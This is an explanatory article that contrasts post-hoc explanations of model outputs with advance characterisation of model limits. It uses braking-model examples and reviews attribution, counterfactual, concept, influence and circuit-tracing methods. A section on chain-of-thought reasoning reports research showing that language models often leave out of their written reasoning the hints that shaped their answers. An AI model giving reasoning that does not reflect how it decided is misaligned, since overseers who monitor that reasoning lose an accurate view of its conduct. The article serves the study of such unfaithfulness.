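# Explaining a Model's Output After the Fact and Knowing Its Limits in Advance

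## Two different questions about a trained model

A trained model is a mathematical function whose numerical parameters a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples. Hospitals use trained models to flag suspicious scans, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images. Language models, which produce text piece by piece, are also trained models. A large model has millions or billions of parameters, and no engineer chose any of them individually. The designer of a conventional machine usually knows both why it behaved as it did and what its limits are, but with a trained model, people have to establish each of these separately.

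A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output, produced after the output. An *ex ante characterisation* is a statement of how the model behaves over a whole set of inputs or conditions, established before use. For example, a radiologist who disputes one flagged scan wants an explanation, while a hospital about to connect the same model to a different make of scanner wants a characterisation.

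People have good reasons to want both an explanation of a model's output and advance knowledge of its limits. Without some account of why a model made a prediction, they find it hard to trust, audit or debug the model, or to appeal against a decision, according to *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers also require reliability, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for compute-intensive simulators, defines as the probability that a system performs its intended function under specified conditions for a defined period. A claim of reliability is therefore about future performance, including on cases that nobody has yet seen.

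### Specification, failure set and tolerance

The model is a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. A *specification* assigns to each input x a set S(x) of acceptable outputs, and the model meets the specification at x when f(x) is in S(x).

Some specifications are easy to write down. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers systems such as cars and aircraft, in which software and physical parts interact over time. It gives a specification for collision avoidance that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Writing a specification for recognizing pedestrians in photographs is harder, because no formula picks out the images that contain one. Researchers commonly settle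 for requiring that the output stay the same for all images close to one whose correct label they know.

The *failure set* F contains all the inputs on which the model breaks its specification:

F = { x in X : f(x) is not in S(x) }

The *tolerance* at an input x₀, which the literature also calls the robustness radius, is the largest change to that input, in a stated measure, that leaves the output acceptable. With d(x, x₀) for the size of the change:

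T(x₀) = the largest r such that f(x) is in S(x) for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ r

Tolerance has to account for every change up to size r, because a model that still works after one change of size r may fail after another that is the same size or smaller. Tolerance is in effect the distance from x₀ to the nearest point of the failure set.

The size of a change also depends on how it is measured, so a tolerance quoted without its measure is close to meaningless. If each of the 10,000 pixels in an image shifts by 0.01, the change is 0.01 when measured by the largest shift in any pixel, but 1 when measured as straight-line distance in a space of 10,000 dimensions.

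### Two braking models

Two very small models illustrate these definitions. Each computes a score from one number x and brakes the car when the score is at least 0.5. The number x is the strength of the car's obstacle signal, which is 1 for a clean reading and lower when fog or dirt weakens it. We assume a real obstacle is ahead, so braking is the only acceptable output at every x. The function relu(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

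- Model A has the score relu(x).
- Model B has the score 10·relu(x − 0.85) − 10·relu(x − 0.95).

| Signal x | Score of A | A brakes? | Score of B | B brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | yes | 0.3 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.0 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.0 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | no | 0.0 | no |

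Model A stops braking below x = 0.5, and model B stops braking below x = 0.90. Both brake for any signal stronger than 1, because A's score keeps rising and B's stays at 1. At x = 1, A therefore has a tolerance of 0.5 and B has a tolerance of 0.10. The two models look identical on the clean reading alone, because both brake with a score of 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold.

That last figure is easily mistaken for a tolerance, partly because engineers call both "robustness". In the survey by Corso and colleagues, robustness measures by how much an outcome satisfies a specification. For example, two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically satisfy the separation rule with 100 feet to spare. This margin is a distance in the outcome, and the slope of the function determines how it converts into a tolerance, which is a distance in the input. Models A and B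 have the same margin in their scores, but their tolerances differ by a factor of five.

### One input, every input, or a probability

An explanation starts from a model f, a single input x₀ that somebody has already given it, and the resulting output f(x₀). Model B braked at x = 1 because both of its units were active, they contributed 1.5 and −0.5, and their sum, 1, is above the threshold. This explanation is correct and complete, but it doesn't include the number 0.90. Explanation methods for large networks, including those that score each part of the input for its contribution, often query the model at neighbouring inputs, but they still aim to explain one output.

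A characterisation quantifies over many inputs, and it comes in two main forms. One is universal: f(x) is in S(x) for every x in some region R. "Model B brakes for every signal between 0.90 and 1" is a claim of this form, and programs known as verifiers try to prove such claims for real networks. The other form is probabilistic. If inputs arrive with a probability distribution p, the failure probability is

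P_fail = the probability, when x is drawn from p, that f(x) is not in S(x)

and the claim is that P_fail does not exceed some small number δ. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, describes its output in these terms: a bounded claim, established before deployment, about the probability of failure over a certified domain. Such a guarantee, together with the assumptions under which it holds, is a *certificate*. Inputs from outside the domain fall outside the certificate.

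A model's failure probability can change while its tolerance stays the same. Suppose that signals are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1. Model A never fails, and model B fails two times in three. If instead 99 per cent of signals lie above 0.95 and only 1 per cent fall between 0.7 and 0.9, model B's failure probability drops to about 1 per cent, although its tolerance at x = 1 is still 0.10. A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and a change in the surroundings can invalidate it.

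*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) covers both kinds of trouble by proposing to split a model's error rate on unseen inputs into two parts. One part is due to fragility, where a disturbed input breaks the model, and the rest is due to ordinary failure to generalise. From a safety standpoint, the paper treats fragility as a sign that whoever wrote the requirements inadequately described the operating conditions and the inputs they produce. For example, a reading of 0.88 from a dirty sensor would surprise a team only if its description had left out dirty sensors.

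The evidence for the two kinds of statement also accumulates differently. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no number of good outputs proves it while some inputs remain untested, even if each output has a satisfying explanation. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in safety validation: searching for counterexamples, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Once a search finds a failing input, there is again a single case to explain. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), engineers then want to either reproduce the failure or avoid it. Sufficient causes help them reproduce it, and necessary causes help them avoid and repair it. An explanation can therefore help engineers develop the next version of a system, but that version still needs its own characterisation.

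Machine-learning practitioners often treat "sensitivity analysis" and "feature importance" as synonyms, which blurs their difference in scope. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* distinguishes traditional sensitivity analysis, which traces how uncertainty in the inputs spreads into the output across the whole design space, from feature importance, which assigns weights to a predictor's inputs.

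### Envelopes and margins

Engineers in older fields have a standard way of recording what a thing can withstand. They draw a boundary, called an envelope, between the combinations of conditions it survives and those it does not.

Take a flat metal plate under two stresses at right angles, σ₁ and σ₂, with tension positive and compression negative. Let σ_Y be the stress at which the metal yields, meaning that it starts to deform permanently, when only one stress acts. Under the von Mises criterion, as MechRef's *Solid Mechanics Reference* sets it out, the plate yields when

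√(σ₁² − σ₁σ₂ + σ₂²) ≥ σ_Y

The boundary is an ellipse when plotted on axes of σ₁ and σ₂, and the metal fails outside it. A stress of 80 per cent of σ_Y is safe on its own. If two such stresses are both tensions, the left-hand side is 0.8 σ_Y and the plate holds. If one is a tension and the other a compression, the left-hand side is about 1.39 σ_Y and the plate yields. A second stress can also make an unsafe one safe. A tension of 1.1 σ_Y would deform the plate on its own, but adding a tension of 0.55 σ_Y across it lowers the left-hand side to about 0.95 σ_Y. Separate limits for each load can't express this, so the envelope has to be a boundary in the space of combinations.

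The ellipse comes from theory, but other envelopes come from testing samples until they break. *The Mohr Failure Envelope*, a teaching page from San Diego State University (SDSU), describes rock tests in which experimenters commonly hold the confining pressure and temperature constant and raise the largest stress until the sample fails. SDSU's *Visualizing Stress* fits a line through the failure points for sandstone from Berea, Ohio. The rock should be stable below the line and is likely to fail above it. The line holds for the conditions of the experiment, and because it is a best fit to scattered data, the boundary is less sharp than it looks on the page.

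Aviation uses an envelope as a condition of approval. The United States' airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, published in the eCFR, require the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and within a boundary called the V-n diagram. The load factor is the ratio of the aerodynamic force perpendicular to the aircraft's long axis to the aircraft's weight. It is about 1 in level flight and rises in a pull-up or a steep turn. For a design take-off weight of W pounds, the upper boundary must be at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), but never below 2.5, and it need not exceed 3.8. The minimum is therefore 3.3 for an aircraft of 10,000 pounds and 2.5 for one of 50,000 pounds or more. The lower boundary is −1 up to the design cruising speed, then rises in a straight line to zero at the design dive speed. Applicants must examine enough points on and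 inside the boundary to find the greatest load on each part of the structure.

A *safety margin* is the gap that designers leave between the conditions they expect and the conditions that would cause failure. The same standards distinguish the limit load, the largest load expected in service, from the ultimate load, which is normally 1.5 times as large. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The standards also set a speed margin by limiting the cruising speed to 0.8 of the dive speed, unless the applicant justifies a smaller gap with a calculation that allows for an upset in flight, gusts, instrument errors and variations between airframes.

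Safety margins protect against more severe versions of the problems designers anticipated, but not against problems they missed. A factor of 1.5 assumes that the analyst has listed the failure modes that matter, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues. For example, many people in aviation believed that no movement of the controls could break an aircraft's structure below its design manoeuvring speed. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001, regulators clarified that repeated large control inputs can break the structure at any speed. The older yaw condition in the standards has the pilot push the rudder fully to one side, hold it there and let it return to neutral. Until 2022, the standards had no condition in which the rudder swings fully from side to side several times.

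### Failure envelopes and operating conditions for models

The same idea applies to trained models if we describe operating conditions instead of exact inputs. An operator usually cannot predict the exact images a camera will deliver, but can say something about fog, speed, lighting and the age of the sensor. Let c be a set of such conditions. Each c produces a distribution of inputs, and therefore a failure rate q(c), the probability that f(x) is not in S(x) under those conditions. The *failure envelope* is the boundary of the region where q(c) ≤ δ. Beyond it, the model fails its specification more often than allowed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses a related term, "competence envelope".

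The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set D of operating conditions, with their ranges, for which a system is designed and approved. People choose the ODD, and a sound choice keeps D inside the model's failure envelope with a margin. The envelope is a property of the model, whether or not anyone has measured it.

Suppose each step on a fog scale lowers the obstacle signal by 0.1. Model A brakes up to fog level 5 and model B up to fog level 1. If the ODD runs from level 0 to level 3, A has two levels of margin and B fails inside its approved conditions. Real sensors are noisy, so failure rates climb gradually with the fog instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The definition therefore needs a required rate.

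Combinations of conditions matter here, as they do for the metal plate. If fog at level 3 reduces the signal by 0.3 and a dirty lens reduces it by another 0.3, model A works under either condition alone (x = 0.7) but fails under both together (x = 0.4). Tests that varied one condition at a time would miss this failure.

### Ex ante and ante-hoc

*Ante-hoc* interpretability, another term that can cause confusion, means building a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few terms. Its advocates object that explanations added afterwards only approximate the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who challenges one of the standard post-hoc explanations is challenging an approximation built by a different system with different logic. A readable model avoids that problem because its own rules or formula serve as the explanation.

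"Ante-hoc" describes how a model is built, while "ex ante" describes when a claim about its behaviour is established. Neither implies the other. Models A and B are as readable as models get, but B's tolerance, 0.90, does not appear in its formula, so a reader has to solve 10(x − 0.85) = 0.5 to find it. This is quick with two units, but with a few hundred interacting rules, a person could follow every rule and still not know where the failure set begins.

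Engineers can also characterise a model that nobody can interpret. The certificate in *Bounding the Black Box* needs no access to the model's internals (its weights, activations and gradients), and the proposal leaves explainability to other instruments. Philosophers have a similar disagreement. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán contrasts two views of what justifies trust in an algorithm. On one, trust is justified by showing how the algorithm's mechanism produces its outputs. On the other, which he calls computational reliabilism, the justification lies outside the algorithm, in evidence that it is reliable.

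## How an output is explained after the fact

A reader can explain model B's output by reading its formula, but nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers have developed methods that compute an explanation. Some change the input and record how the output changes, while others examine the model's internals or its training examples. A language model can also write out reasoning before it answers, and many readers take that text as an explanation.

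### Input gradients

The simplest method measures how steeply the output responds to each part of the input. Given a model f and an input x, it computes the partial derivative ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ for each part xᵢ. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, which software usually displays as a heat map called a saliency map. The result is a *feature attribution*, a score for each part of an input that is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output.

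A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one part of the input changes by an infinitesimal amount. It applies only at x and doesn't measure how far from x that rate continues. At x = 1, model A has a gradient of 1 and model B has a gradient of 0, because B's score is flat there. A is therefore the more sensitive model by gradient, even though its tolerance is five times B's.

A zero gradient can also mislead as an explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the output, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

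### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, uses a neighbourhood of the input instead of a single point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without access to its internals. The procedure for one input is:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image.
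2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, using at most K parts.

The explanation is a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94 per cent of posts held back from training, but the list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Other researchers have since tested how reliably people find defects in models by reading such explanations.

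LIME's weights estimate how much the score changes when parts of this input are removed, averaged over a neighbourhood of width σ. The estimates apply only to altered copies near the original, and only as far as a linear function fits the model's scores there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits, and note that a locally faithful explanation need not be faithful elsewhere. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned images as "retro", for example, no list of image patches can express the reason. LIME also doesn't test the effect of fog or a dirty lens unless someone adds them to the ways of altering the input.

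The answer can depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose we fit a straight line directly to model B's score, using signals spread evenly around x = 1 and weighted equally. The slope is 0 if the signals lie within 0.05 of 1, about 2.7 if they lie within 0.2, and about 0.74 if they lie within 1. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood, but none shows that B stops braking below 0.90. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) likewise found that local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even with a single variable.

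### Shapley values and SHAP

When the parts of an input interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model outputs under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Let v(S) be the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S. With M features in total, the value for feature i is

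φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A third braking model uses a camera signal c and a radar signal r, each equal to 1 on a clear reading and 0 when absent. Its score is 0.2c + 0.1r + 0.6cr, and it brakes when the score is at least 0.5. The last term is an interaction, which contributes only when both signals are present.

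| Signals present | Score | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | no |
| Camera only | 0.2 | no |
| Radar only | 0.1 | no |
| Both | 0.9 | yes |

With two features there are two orderings, each with a weight of ½:

φ_camera = ½(0.2 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

φ_radar = ½(0.1 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4

The values add up to 0.9, and the formula splits the interaction term evenly between the two signals. Without radar, the score is 0.2 and the car does not brake. A reader could easily conclude that it would still brake by subtracting the radar's 0.4 from 0.9, which leaves 0.5.

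Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing feature. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so SHAP fills it with values from a background dataset and averages the resulting outputs. If the two signals in that dataset vary independently around an average of 0.5, the starting score is 0.3 instead of 0, and the Shapley values become 0.325 for the camera and 0.275 for the radar. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, only Shapley values have three properties: they add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The theorem does not determine which background dataset to use.

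A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution to the gap between this output and the average output over the background data. It holds only for this input and this background. The calculation covers many mixtures of this input's values and background values, but it reports only an average over them, which can hide a mixture on which the model fails. The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample by weighted regression, much as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula.

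### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix the zero gradient in their example. The method needs a *baseline* x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

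In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With a baseline of 0, the signal gets an attribution of 1 in both model A and model B, because both scores rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. The two models therefore get the same explanation even though their tolerances differ.

The choice of baseline matters because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes the attribution zero for any part of the input that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution even if the model relies on a dark silhouette to detect a pedestrian. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the model's output.

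The choice of path also affects the attributions. Suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give different conditions that do identify the method uniquely. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), completeness and most of the other properties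 hold for any path.

Integrated Gradients takes the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for one chosen baseline, and divides that difference among the parts of the input. It uses only the model's behaviour along one chosen path from the baseline to the input.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have produced a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. To find such an input, they hold the model fixed and search for the x′ that minimises

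λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The result is a changed input, and it shows one way in which the decision would have been different.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the distance d has to combine quantities such as income and age, which have no common scale. Wachter and colleagues show how scaling affects the result, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they searched for a change that would lower the predicted grade to average. With plain squared distance, the search gave an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6,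 which is impossible. After they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, it gave an exam score of 33.1 and a grade average of 3.5.

In the same experiment, the counterfactual search changed black students' recorded race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

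Of the methods in this section, counterfactuals have the closest connection to tolerance. Suppose the specification requires the output to stay the same around x₀, and a search finds an input x′ with a different output. Then the model fails at a known distance, and

T(x₀) < d(x₀, x′)

A search on model B that starts from x = 1 and stops at 0.88 proves that B's tolerance is below 0.12. The true figure is 0.10. The search gives no lower bound, because it could have missed a failure much closer to the start. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from several random points because it can settle on a solution that is better only than those nearby. More restarts make a miss less likely but don't rule it out. A lower bound requires a proof that no input within some distance fails.

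The upper bound also requires that the distance use the same measure as the tolerance and that the new output break the specification. A loan model that approves an applicant once her income rises by half is probably working as intended, so this counterfactual gives no information about a failure.

Wachter and colleagues observe that security researchers already call the smallest change that flips a classifier's output an *adversarial perturbation*. In images, such changes are often barely visible, and the altered image may be unlike anything a camera would record. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists further requirements that researchers have added to make explanations useful, including that the new input be realistic and that the person be able to bring it about. These requirements tend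 to push the counterfactual further from the original input. It still gives a valid upper bound on the tolerance, but a looser one.

### Concept scores

Individual pixels are often the wrong units for explaining whether stripes led a model to classify an image as a zebra. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, to test for concepts like stripes. The user collects examples of a concept, such as 30 images of striped things, and a set of random images. Both sets go through the model, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations they produce at one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

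For one input x with activations a(x), the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where h computes the class score from the activations. A positive value means that a very small step towards "striped" inside the network would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), values near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate a mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence.

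This method covers a whole class of images instead of one output, so it resembles a characterisation more than the others do. Its score still describes only the images tried. A score of 0.9 means that the sensitivity was positive for 90% of them, and each sensitivity is a derivative at a single point. Because the score uses only the sign, a negligible sensitivity counts as much as a large one. The score also doesn't show how much striping it would take to change the label.

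Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the related practice of averaging the score over several random sets. Repetition may not help if the classifier finds the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that vectors from support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, can lead to arbitrary TCAV scores.

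### Influential training examples

The methods so far treat the model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead ask how an output would have changed if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every example would answer this directly but takes far too long. They approximate the answer with

change in loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

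Here n is the number of training examples, z is the example to remove, and z_test is the case to explain. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and its gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive result means removing z would have increased the error on z_test, so z helped. The explanation is a ranking of the training examples by this number.

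Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, retraining each time, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, and that training reached its minimum. Large neural networks usually violate both assumptions.

The evidence on influence rankings for language models is mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on small models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one model with the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact and one without them, to confirm that the model learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. Then they checked whether influence rankings recovered the sentences.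 On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on larger models, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that does not use the model, beats gradient-based rankings on some benchmarks and loses on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

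Part of the difficulty lies in asking what would change if one training example were removed. If a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they are the reason the model can state it. The effect of a removal also varies with the randomness of retraining. An influence ranking considers the removal of one example at a time, for one output of one trained model, and does not show how the output would change if the input were different.

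### Tracing a computation through the internals

Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct the steps by which a language model arrived at one particular next word. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers train *transcoders*, which imitate parts of the model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes both images and text:

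1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position in the text.
2. Run one prompt, and freeze every nonlinear part of the computation at the value it took. This includes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Because of the freezing, these contributions simply add up.
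4. Delete the negligible connections and have human experts interpret what remains.

The result is an *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the possible next words. It shows which features contributed to the output on this prompt, given the attention patterns that occurred, but not why those patterns arose. The model is linear only around this one input, so a reworded prompt, which can activate different features, needs a new graph.

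The substitute model's exact match with the original's output on the chosen prompt is weak evidence that the graph is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is guaranteed because error terms in the graph absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The survey also describes a study of how Pythia-70M, a small research model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas roughly 1,500 individual neurons were needed to account for half. The circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller still and had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. Removing some of the error terms also severely disrupted the model. The explanation therefore left out a substantial part of the computation.

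### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to read, and it requires no further computation. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer, but the way a model produces text doesn't guarantee this. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes growing interest in using chains of thought to interpret and monitor models.

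A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the answer changes to match the hint and the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning omits something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research and reports that both Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found such omissions frequently. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

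The same review also cites more favourable results. Two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can probably copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. A chain of thought for a long calculation may therefore deserve more trust than one for a question the model could answer immediately. Levy and colleagues (2025) argue that the text is better seen as storage for the computation than as a message to a reader. On that view, a step can be necessary for reaching the answer even if its plain meaning is not the reason for that answer.

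*Position* describes one way to check a particular chain of thought. Researchers alter the prompt based on the factors that the chain of thought named as decisive, then see whether the model behaves as its stated reasoning implies. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. Raising the income in the prompt should then change the answer, but changing the applicant's name should not. A mismatch shows that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, while a match supports it only for the prompts tested.

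Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected words of the reasoning and builds a graph for each sentence, to look for places where the two diverge. This comparison has the same limits as the graphs, including that their features miss part of the computation. Even a faithful chain of thought would explain only one answer to one prompt, and because most language models generate words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different reasoning on another run.

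## What explanations reveal about inputs not yet seen

People usually want to use an explanation of one output to draw conclusions about other inputs also. A doctor who sees that a heat map is blank over a hospital's watermark concludes that the watermark doesn't affect the model. A loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income concludes that earning more would help. These conclusions are about the same scan without the watermark and the same application with a higher income. Researchers have studied such inferences using proofs, deliberately defective models and human participants.

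### Equal attributions, unequal tolerances

With a baseline of 0, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the input an attribution of 1 in models A and B. They must, because both methods divide the whole difference between the output and the baseline output among the inputs, and these models have only one input. The gradients at x = 1 differ, but B's gradient makes it look insensitive even though B is the more fragile model.

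A wider baseline brings in more of the model's behaviour, so it might seem to help. If the background data are signals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attribution is the output at x = 1 minus the average output over the background. A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0.9.

These numbers differ only because of how the models respond to weaker signals, and it is easy to make them equal again. Model C adds a bump to B's score:

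C(x) = B(x) + 2.5·relu(x) − 5·relu(x − 0.4) + 2.5·relu(x − 0.8)

The bump rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.4 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.8. It raises the average score to 0.5 and changes nothing above x = 0.8.

| Model | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline spread over 0 to 1 | Gradient at x = 1 | Tolerance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |
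| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

A and C have the same attribution under either baseline, although C stops braking below 0.90. With the spread-out baseline, making the bump taller or deeper could give C any attribution without changing its outputs above 0.8.

### Why the attributions leave the question open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

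The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around the input x, and the baseline includes some values outside the part of that interval the user is asking about. A single training example outside it is enough, and so is an all-black image.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line segments elsewhere. Networks built from relu units meet this condition at reasonable sizes.

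Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. In the braking example, the null hypothesis could be that the car keeps braking when the signal weakens by up to 0.2, and the alternative that it stops. An engineer sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. *Specificity* is the probability that she correctly keeps it, for the least favourable model that satisfies it. *Sensitivity* is the probability that she correctly rejects it, for the least favourable model that satisfies the alternative. A perfect test scores 1 on both, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both. For complete and linear methods, the theorem is

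specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing already achieves equality here, so the attribution guarantees no improvement on it.

The proof works like the bump in model C. For any behaviour near x and any number φ, there is a model that behaves that way near x and whose attribution for the feature is φ. Linearity reduces the problem to a function of one feature. Completeness then relates the attribution to the function's average over the baseline, which can take any value because the function is unconstrained far from x. Two models, such as A and C, can therefore behave in opposite ways near x and have the same attribution. If the engineer rejects the null hypothesis with probability h when she sees that attribution, she is right about C with probability h and right about A with probability 1 − h. Her sensitivity is at most h and her specificity at most 1 − h, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

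Two different models can share an attribution because any short summary of a complex function leaves something out. The theorem shows the stronger result that, for any difference in behaviour the engineer wants to detect, some models differ in exactly that way and have the same attribution.

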